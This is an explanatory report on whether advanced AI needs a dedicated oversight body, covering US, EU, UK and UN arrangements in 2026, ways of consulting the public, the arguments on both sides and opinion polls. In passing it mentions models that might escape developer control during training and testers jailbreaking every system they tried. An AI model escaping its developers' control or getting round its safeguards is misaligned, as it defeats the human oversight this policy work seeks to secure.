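# Public Deliberation on Whether Advanced AI Needs a Dedicated Oversight Body

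## What an AI oversight body is and how the public can be asked about one

An AI oversight body is an institution that checks how companies build, test and release artificial intelligence, and in some cases can make them stop. Regulators already oversee AI used in their own fields. For example, a financial supervisor looks at a bank's lending software, and a medicines regulator looks at a diagnostic tool. Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop. People use the same system to write software, ask about symptoms and draft contracts, so it doesn't fit within any one regulator's field. Governments therefore have to decide who, if anyone, should be specifically responsible for overseeing it. They can create a dedicated oversight body, meaning a public institution whose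 main task is to monitor, test, license or regulate AI. They can also give the work to existing regulators or leave it to the companies.

The decision became more urgent in 2026. Security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing put pressure on governments to regulate, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The decision is partly technical, but it also concerns how much risk people will accept and whom they trust to judge it, and the public has as good a claim to an opinion on those questions as anyone. Governments and researchers can collect that opinion quickly with a poll, or slowly through public deliberation, a discussion in which members of the public learn about an issue, hear opposing arguments and give reasons before they judge.

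### From company promises to international inspectors

The weakest arrangement is a voluntary commitment, under which companies police themselves. The most prominent current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, during training and after release, for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and then an external auditor check that the monitoring works, and a committee of the company's board oversees both.

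Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. The signatories also left open who the auditors would be and what they would have to test. Reporting stops at the company's own board, so the accord does not require an auditor who finds something alarming to tell anyone outside. In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, by which time they also "aim" to have held the first board committee meetings. These dates let outsiders see whether a company is late, though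 the accord still sets no penalty for lateness.

An advisory panel has expertise but no powers. The United Nations has one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members assess the evidence on seven subjects, from the state of AI science to child safety, and governments may use or ignore the result. In a statement that appears in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs enough distance from governments to be credible and enough political judgment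 to be useful to them. He adds that panels lose their authority when they lose this balance.

A testing institute examines AI systems directly. The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test the most powerful models before release if the developers let them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises this work but states that "AISI is not a regulator". It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a new model before release, that it learns of incidents, or that anyone acts when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

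Existing regulators have legal powers within their sectors. According to Crowell & Moring, two US agencies are investigating alleged harms from AI: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which handles financial markets. A company may well fear the FTC more than a testing institute. But while the FTC can pursue a firm that deceives its customers, no sector regulator is obviously responsible for whether a model still in training might escape its developer's control.

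A new regulator that can license or stop systems would be stronger still. The nearest working example is the European Union's AI Office, a part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before these powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Providers also don't need a licence to release a model. A licensing regulator would keep a model off the market until officials had approved it, as medicines regulators do with drugs.

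The strongest form of oversight body would be an international agency with its own inspectors, but none exists for AI. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and that several European groups urged EU leaders in November to support it.

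The order from weak to strong is only rough, because a body's power is separate from how much it specialises in AI. AISI specialises in AI but cannot order a company to do anything. The FTC can take companies to court but spends most of its time on other things. Anyone designing an oversight body or writing a question about one has to decide both how much power it has and how much it specialises.

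### What exists in December 2026

The United States has no federal law on advanced AI and no regulator dedicated to it. Since the accord, the administration has mostly added coordination. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the chairman of the FTC and two other officials. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise or misuse American AI. Its brief does not cover whether a developer's own model is safe.

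US authorities have intervened in AI even without a dedicated regulator. In June Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Some states have gone further than Congress. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in the autumn that create a process for validating AI auditors. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, which may change the federal position. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for rules on frontier models, though any bill will still need to get past the same president.

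The European Union has the strongest powers of the four and has begun to use the milder ones. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads the requests as the end of a very cooperative period. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents they had had, where the incidents affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. There was no public record that it had restricted or fined either company.

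The AI Act's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December, with national authorities and the AI Office sharing enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses have been postponed to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

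The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an admired testing body with no law behind it. In October the government promised it a further £120 million. In November a Commons select committee called for a separate regulator with power to pause or prohibit AI systems (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). Later that month AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister to brief him on the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham then told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's account of his appearance, *We need to draw a line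 in the sand*, includes an appeal to companies to be transparent and work with AISI, but does not mention an AI safety bill or a regulator.

Attention to AI at the United Nations has grown much faster than the UN's authority over it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*) that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework with "credible, independent oversight mechanisms", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The organisers had said beforehand that they did not intend to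 negotiate rules or set up an international regime. The UN's scientific panel therefore remains an adviser, and no UN body can inspect an AI company.

### Five ways of asking the public

All four authorities still have choices to make and could consult the public on them in at least five ways. The methods differ in who answers and equally in what those people know when they answer.

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | What comes out | Does it bind anyone? |
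|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample meant to represent the population | Nothing beyond the wording of the question | Percentages for each answer | No |
| Informed survey | A similar sample, each person answering alone | A briefing, with arguments for and against | Percentages after the briefing | No |
| Mini-public | A small group that resembles the population | Evidence and opposing arguments, which members then discuss | Recommendations, or opinions measured before and after | Rarely; an authority may promise a reply |
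| Public consultation | Anyone who chooses to answer | The official proposal, if they read it | Written comments | No, though the law may oblige officials to consider them |
| Referendum | All eligible voters who turn out | Whatever the campaigns and the press tell them | A majority for or against | Sometimes; others are only advisory |

An opinion poll is quick and cheap, and it works well when people already have a view. One poll that Crowell & Moring cite found that 53% of respondents preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence", a question people can answer without a briefing. Answers about larger subjects are harder to interpret. In one exit poll after the midterms, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The subject mattered to them, but a voter angry about electricity bills and a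 voter afraid of machines that escape control could both have given that answer, and it doesn't show what either would want a government to set up.

An informed survey tries to fix this by giving each respondent a short briefing and the main arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. It can still reach a large sample. But respondents read alone and cannot ask what a licence would cost or who would run the new body, so their answers depend heavily on who writes the briefing.

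Participants in a mini-public can ask questions. Organisers usually choose members by lottery and adjust the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and education, a procedure known as sortition. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days and writes recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after its members deliberate. Few people can take part in either, and the rest of the country has not heard what they heard, so the result is better evidence of what people would think after learning about the issue than of what they think now.

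Anyone can reply to a public consultation, so the respondents are not a sample selected to represent the public. They tend to have a direct stake or a job that involves reading draft guidelines, and their comments can improve a text without revealing much about general opinion. The European Commission is running two consultations on the AI Act this winter. It is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on guidelines for the new bans, and until 15 January on a template that certain organisations using high-risk AI must fill in to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The EU has already decided to have the bans and the assessments, and the Commission is now asking how they should work.

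Meeting with organised groups is different from consulting the public, although officials sometimes present it as public outreach. The Super Intelligence Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones. Such people may know a great deal and argue well for the citizens they have in mind, but they come as advocates, and their agreement with one another doesn't show whether the public agrees.

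A referendum reaches the most people and can carry the most force. Crowell & Moring report that in November 2026 American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A data centre suits a ballot fairly well because it has a site and neighbours, and voters can say yes or no to it. Designing an oversight body involves connected choices about powers, independence, staff and money, which someone has to reduce to a single proposition before anyone can vote.

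### Whether to regulate, and who should do it

Whatever the method, asking people whether they want AI regulated is different from asking whether they want a new body to regulate it. Two bills before the US Congress illustrate the difference. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require a new agency. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. A person who says they want AI regulated could be thinking of either bill.

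People who support AI regulation could even be endorsing a law that denies a new regulator the power to stop models. Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to press reports relayed by CNA, the draft would expressly forbid every other federal department or agency to suspend a model.

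Campaigners for strict rules do not always ask for a new institution. In a letter to the Senate, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) demanded compulsory independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government, not the companies (ARI, 2026). The coalition did not say which part of the government should do the work.

People can also want a dedicated AI body without wanting regulation. Someone might support a well-funded testing institute on the British model but oppose binding rules, perhaps fearing that the rules would soon be out of date. Someone else might want strict rules but no new agency, and be content for the Commerce Department or the FTC to enforce them. If a pollster asked only whether AI should be regulated, the first would say no and the second yes, and a government that took those answers as views on a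 new agency would misread both. To learn what they want, it would have to ask separately about the rules, the powers and the institution, and name the alternative each time, such as a new agency rather than an existing department, or a power to stop models rather than a power to test them.

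## Arguments for and against a separate body for advanced AI

On 14 September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of members from both Houses, proposed a single regulator for AI. It had questioned regulators, companies and the AI minister at public hearings that ended in February. Its inquiry covers most of the arguments that members of the public would have to weigh, many of them made by people whose own jobs would change if the proposal were adopted.

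### What the committee wanted

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that British law on AI is fragmented and mostly takes effect too late, after a system is already in use. It asked for an AI bill and an independent oversight body with its own legal powers. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose. The table compares the proposed body's main powers, as listed in a law firm's summary on Mondaq, with what British authorities can do now.

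| Task | Who can do it in the UK now | What the committee proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Test a powerful model before release | AISI, if the developer agrees | Developers would have to submit new models to AISI |
| Refuse to let a risky system onto the market | None of the three regulators that the committee questioned together | The new body, which would approve high-risk uses in advance |
| Take a harmful system off the market | It depends on the harm; the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to some online services | The new body, for any system with unacceptable risks |
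| Set rules for AI companies | Each regulator, within its own law | The new body, through mandatory codes of practice with sanctions |
| Give one person a remedy | The courts, or a regulator where the law provides for it | The new body, without prohibitive costs for that person |

The committee would also ban some things outright, including subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and the development of AI so powerful that it might escape human control. A private member's bill on superintelligence also addresses this last concern. The new body would cover all AI, from recruitment software to frontier models. Both it and AISI would test systems, so the bill would have to state which of them makes the final decision on a frontier model.

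The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection, was less worried about the law. It told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the challenges AI poses to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". But William Malcolm, an executive director of the ICO, accepted at a hearing in February that there were open questions about general-purpose models themselves, according to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The ICO's claim was about the law on personal data, and a model that can break into computer systems may be dangerous even if its developer handles personal data perfectly.

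### The case for a new body

Suppose a developer sells a model to a recruitment firm, and the firm's software rejects applicants because of their race. The applicants can pursue the firm under the Equality Act. They may have no claim against the developer, because the Act doesn't extend to dealings between businesses, as a second law-firm commentary on Mondaq explains. The Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities. Strict liability for defective products covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, and developers can exclude much of their remaining liability by contract. The law therefore often doesn't reach the company best placed to fix a fault at its source.

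Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thinks this gap is smaller than the committee does. In his evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, transcribed in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he pointed out that data protection and other laws already bind developers, and that the government was making them criminally liable over models that can create child sexual abuse material. But each of these laws deals with one kind of harm, and none requires a developer to show that a model is safe in general. A bigger problem for the committee is that its argument supports new duties more directly than a new institution. Parliament could extend the Equality Act to developers and leave the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) to enforce it.

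Fragmentation is a better reason to create an institution. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and a person with a complaint has to work out which one to approach. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee about an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. The only clear way he could find to complain was to go to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support.

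Gaps in regulation are also easier to miss when nobody is responsible for looking at the whole field. Narayan said the government had found one in online safety law, which didn't cover some AI chatbots, and had sought powers to close it. Asked about the rest of the economy, he said he had not seen a single analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. A committee of MPs had requested one in 2023.

Regulators could fix some of this by coordinating better. Four of them, including Ofcom and the ICO, already work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the committee that four was about the right number, partly because larger groups are harder to coordinate. However, that leaves out most of the 13 regulators. Breeze did not rule out a coordinating body, but said Ofcom would want it to delegate to Ofcom whatever fell within its expertise. Such a body could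 be much smaller than the one the committee proposed.

Another argument for a new body is that it would bring together the few people who know how to examine a frontier model. Ofcom told the committee that it employed around 60 AI and machine-learning experts. The EHRC could hardly match that on a budget that successive governments have held at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson counts as a 35% cut over ten years. She argued, however, that the government should respond to the shortage by first funding the existing regulators properly and paying for them to work together. A new agency would recruit from the same small pool, perhaps from the regulators themselves.

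Britain already has a central team of this kind. AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Breeze said that AISI's work helps Ofcom understand the development stage, where it has no powers. Scarce expertise is a good reason to keep such a team and let every regulator use it, but it isn't enough to show that the team should also write rules and impose fines.

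For advanced AI, the most important argument concerns the power to refuse approval for a product. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked the three regulators whether any of them could give or withhold approval for a new AI product, and none could. Punishing a company afterwards is enough for most products, because the company can withdraw the product and compensate anyone the product harmed, but it doesn't work when the harm is very large or permanent. For example, no regulator can recall the copies of a model once a developer has published it for anyone to download.

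Narayan answered that AISI tests models before release, with access he called "unparalleled globally". He saw no reason to reform the institute, though he promised to keep the question under review. He may well be right about the access, but AISI has it only because developers agree to it, and the institute has no power to stop a release. Voluntary testing has a good record so far, but that record covers only companies that cooperate, and a legal power is needed for any company that doesn't. That power could still go to an existing department, as it would in the United States under the FRONTIER Act.

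### The case against

People who have regulated medicine or finance for decades know things about those fields that a new AI agency would have to learn. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator risks treating every sector alike. Stephenson told the committee that healthcare was already well regulated, so the EHRC could work through the regulators there. She was less satisfied with social security. When HM Revenue and Customs used AI to look for people who had claimed child benefit after leaving the country, 63% of those it flagged had not left permanently.

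Her two examples suggest a compromise. A central body could leave decisions to a sector regulator that is doing the job well and step in where no regulator is. It would oversee frontier models, since they belong to no single sector.

A new agency would take years to build. Parliament would have to pass a bill, and the agency would then have to hire staff, write codes and settle the first legal challenges. Ludlam and her colleagues point out that an Act would come too late for the risks that already exist. Staffing can also lag behind the law, as it did at the European Union's AI Office, which gained its new powers with a very small evaluation unit. But putting off legislation doesn't save time. Stephenson noted that live facial recognition came into use in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. The quickest route would probably be to give legal powers to AISI,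 which already has staff and test methods.

Overlapping regulation would be a daily nuisance for companies. The maker of an AI diagnostic tool might have to satisfy the medicines regulator, the ICO and the new body about the same product. The bill could name one of them as the lead regulator for each type of product, but the maker would still have another set of codes to follow.

Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A body dedicated to advanced AI would be more exposed to this than most regulators because it would deal with the same few companies every day, hire from them and rely on them for access. British public bodies already rely on these companies. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative will receive £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access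 from OpenAI and Anthropic. The initiative is not a regulator, but a regulator that accepted support on that scale would find it awkward to fine the companies providing it.

Capture is a danger under the present arrangement too. AISI has to stay on good terms with developers to see their models at all, and a legal right of access would free it from that. Such a right would not stop staff from moving between the regulator and the companies, so the law would also need rules on later employment and on publishing decisions. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked the government to give AISI more money. Until AISI and a developer disagree in public, nobody will know whether companies want AISI to be good at its work or are simply comfortable with a tester that can't stop them.

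The fear that a regulator would slow innovation has a technical basis. Developers update AI systems constantly, so there is never a final version to approve. If every update needed fresh approval, British users would often be stuck with old versions, some with security flaws that the developer had already fixed elsewhere. To avoid this, the committee proposed grading the rules by risk, with light duties for most systems and prior approval only for high-risk uses. This would spare most businesses but do less for frontier models, whose updates a regulator would particularly want to see, so the law would have to define how large a change triggers a new review.

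Strict rules might also help rivals abroad, and Britain has limited power to act alone. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. A British regulator could keep their models from British customers but couldn't stop the companies from training them in the United States, where President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority. (Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since many of the people who build Google's Gemini models work in London.) Executives from Microsoft and Meta told the committee that they would welcome more uniform standards across countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Uniform standards would mean that no country was at a disadvantage for having stricter rules than others. But if a government refuses to act until such standards exist, any other government can block its rules by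 withholding agreement.

Finally, AI may be too varied for one regulator. As Stephenson put it, "AI is not one thing." It includes both narrow tools such as live facial recognition and general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. A regulator for everything that uses AI would end up regulating much of the economy. The obvious remedy is a body responsible only for the most capable models. It would deal with a handful of developers and a fairly coherent set of dangers, and would leave recruitment software to its current regulators. But it would not provide the single point of contact, which is the part of the committee's plan that would have helped the Uber Eats driver. Someone could therefore reject the committee's body and still support a smaller one.

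### How the government has answered

The Labour government came to power with a manifesto commitment on the safety of frontier models. In October 2025 a witness told the committee that, if the rumours were true, consultation on the promised bill had slipped into the following year. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the same witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems already in use. In February 2026 Narayan defended the existing approach, in which AISI examines models before release and regulators enforce the law afterwards. In a March answer in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), a minister maintained that the UK already complied with its human rights obligations.

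The committee's September report called for a formal reply, due by 14 November. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The group, which had given evidence to the inquiry, joined other organisations in writing to the prime minister to protest.

The government has changed its position on powers over AI companies. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers in early October as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Later that month, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world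 and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the government would no longer need a developer's permission to do so. This would address much of the argument for compulsory testing but not the argument for independent oversight, because on Smith's account the government itself would hold the powers.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further in tone. A Financial Times commentary, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI looked like a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office in July. By 30 November he was acknowledging that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported. According to 10 Downing Street, he wants other countries to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risk. In Britain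 he offered companies voluntary independent evaluation by AISI. None of this commits him to the separate regulator that the committee proposed.

### Drug regulators and nuclear inspectors

Both sides in the inquiry argued by analogy. Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which can do enormous good or a lot of damage, and said no developed country would consider going without a medicines regulator. Narayan replied that AI was "not medicine" and was much more like the internet. Breeze thought the choice of comparison was the central question. He said governments would normally leave AI to each sector's regulator if it resembles electricity, but it may need something more specific if it resembles pharmaceuticals.

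The drug model fits in several respects. Patients can't judge whether a medicine is safe, and the company that sells it knows more than they do and profits from a quick launch. A regulator therefore examines the evidence before sale and can withdraw the product later. Britain's history is encouraging for AISI's supporters. After the thalidomide disaster, drug companies agreed to submit new products to a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which the government set up in 1963 without statutory powers. Parliament created a legal licensing system in 1968.

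The analogy with drug regulation fails because a drug has a stated use and dose. Researchers can give it to people with one disease and count who recovers, and patients later take the same molecule. A general-purpose model has no complete list of uses, and its developer keeps changing it. Drug side effects also fall mainly on the people who take the drug, whereas a model that helps a hacker harms people who may never have used it. In addition, the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 happened during testing, so a regulator that examined models only just before release would have been too late. Drug regulators partly address this problem by also controlling trials on people, and an AI regulator could likewise require permission for the riskiest stages of training and testing.

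Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses nuclear sites and supervises them from construction to dismantling. Its inspectors watch how the operator behaves over decades rather than relying on a single test of a finished product. This approach suits advanced AI in that the worst accidents would be rare and would harm people far outside the company. It also suits an industry in which a few companies train the largest models in a limited number of big data centres.

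Nuclear inspectors, however, have advantages that AI inspectors lack. Physicists understand how a reactor can fail, and engineers can calculate safety margins in advance, but nobody can yet calculate in the same way what a new model will do. International inspectors, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, can also weigh and seal uranium and plutonium. A model is a set of files that a thief can copy while leaving the originals in place, so an inspector who counts the files afterwards will find nothing missing.

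Each analogy suits different harms. Approval before sale, as in drug regulation, makes sense for recruitment or welfare software that could be unfair, because the harm comes from its use. Continuous supervision, as in nuclear regulation, is a better guide for a model that might escape its developer's control during training. Anyone who briefs the public should therefore present both comparisons and Narayan's comparison with the internet, since hearing that AI is like medicine inclines people towards licensing.

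### Technical questions and value questions

Some disagreements about a new body, such as whether tests can detect the danger, are about facts and can't be settled by a vote. Dame Chi Onwurah, an MP who joined the committee to question Narayan, cited an AISI report of December 2025 in which testers had "jailbroken" every system they tried, meaning they had got it to ignore its safeguards. Testers can evidently find weaknesses, but it's much harder to show that there are none, because a clean result may only mean that they didn't try the right thing. AISI believes, without being certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

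Other disagreements would remain even if the tests were excellent. In a hypothetical case, developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test catches nine of the 10 but also wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones. The regulator could make the test stricter, so that it catches all 10 but wrongly flags 57 safe models. Every regulator that can refuse approval faces this kind of choice. Engineers can try to estimate the error rates, but they have no special authority to decide whether stopping one more dangerous model is worth delaying 38 more safe ones, some of which might have helped doctors find treatments sooner.

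The risks of AI can also fall more heavily on some people than on others. Stephenson told the committee about a Home Office report on the facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database, which found false matches in up to 9.9% of cases for black women, with higher error rates for women and for black people generally. Measuring those rates is a technical job, but whether the police should use the software given this disparity is a question of fairness, and the people who would be wrongly matched have an obvious claim to be heard on it.

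Technical questions and questions of value call for different kinds of public input. On technical questions, a government mainly needs specialists who will tell it when it is wrong. An open consultation can help it find them, along with people like the Uber Eats driver who have seen a system fail. On questions of value, it needs to know what the whole public, including people who would never answer a consultation, would accept after hearing the arguments. The committee wanted the public to have a say in exactly what the law should prohibit. That is largely a question of value, but the committee chose a public consultation, which is better suited to technical questions. Parliament or the new body would face the same kind of question when defining the "unacceptable" risks that would justify taking a system off the market.

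In practice, the question of how much risk to accept has to be answered together with the question of how to measure it. A group of citizens could decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major cyberattack is too great a risk to justify releasing a model. They would still need engineers to tell them whether any test can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten chance.

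## What opinion polls show and how wording changes the answer

In many polls of Americans taken between December 2025 and October 2026, large majorities said that AI worries them and that the government should regulate it more. Respondents agreed much less about who should regulate it, and support for any one arrangement depended on which other answers the poll offered. The United States has no dedicated federal regulator for AI. People in Britain or the European Union, where AISI and the AI Office already exist, would be judging a different change, so the percentages don't apply to them.

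News reports often treat four questions as one: how worried people are, whether they want more rules, who should make the rules, and whether they support a particular body or test. Answers to the first two are fairly consistent, but answers to the last two, which matter more to a government deciding whether to create an institution, vary widely.

### How worried people are

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% said "too slow". The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 people from a panel designed to represent the population, according to Boston 25 News. About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Earlier that month, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a poll in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

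Fear of catastrophe is common too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. The share was roughly the same in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, so the security incidents of summer 2026 seem to have changed few minds on this point. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

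The level of worry a poll records depends on the answers it offers. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025. Six months later, 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). But in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 40% were more anxious than hopeful, and another 26% said they were equally hopeful and anxious. Someone who likes using a chatbot but fears for her job could tell Fox that she is very worried and tell Navigator that she feels both equally, without changing her mind.

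### Whether they want more rules

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks whether the government has done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Its topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026 said too little and 8% said too much. The share saying too little had been 65% in spring. Most respondents took part in both surveys, but the centre's confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have changed.

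Majorities of both parties said in the summer survey that the government had done too little, though the share was higher among Democrats (80%) than Republicans (58%). Figures for independents are less reliable, because there are few of them and pollsters define them differently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), gives 72% for independents, but the topline report for the same survey gives 61%, apparently because the report also counts people who didn't state a party.

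Other pollsters get similar majorities. Navigator found that 66% wanted more AI regulation and 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Fox News, 2026).

Support for AI regulation tends to be highest when the question sets a low bar. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) describes an April survey of 2,840 voters in which 91% supported "some level" of government regulation, a group that includes anyone who would accept a single rule. Only 57% supported significant regulation of AI, compared with 47% for airlines and 28% for social media. Pharmaceuticals were the only industry to score higher, at 61%, so many American voters seem to share Baroness Chakrabarti's view that AI needs about as much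 supervision as medicines.

A question can also offer options that don't match people's views. In October 2026 the University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters in the state for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). Nearly seven in ten said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. The newspaper interviewed Julie Durham, a Republican, who wanted both the government and companies to be accountable, and Alvanetta Alexander, a Democrat, who wanted a regulator outside the companies, either the government or a third party. Neither view fits the two options well, though both women could have chosen the government.

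### Who should make the rules

Pollsters have asked who should be in charge of AI in at least six ways. The table gives the choices and the results.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, no regulation about 10% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Should the federal government or state governments take the lead? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
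| Verasight, April 2026 | Who should be responsible for AI safety? | Companies 43%, government 28%, independent third party 26% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | How much responsibility should each have? (rated separately) | "A great deal": tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
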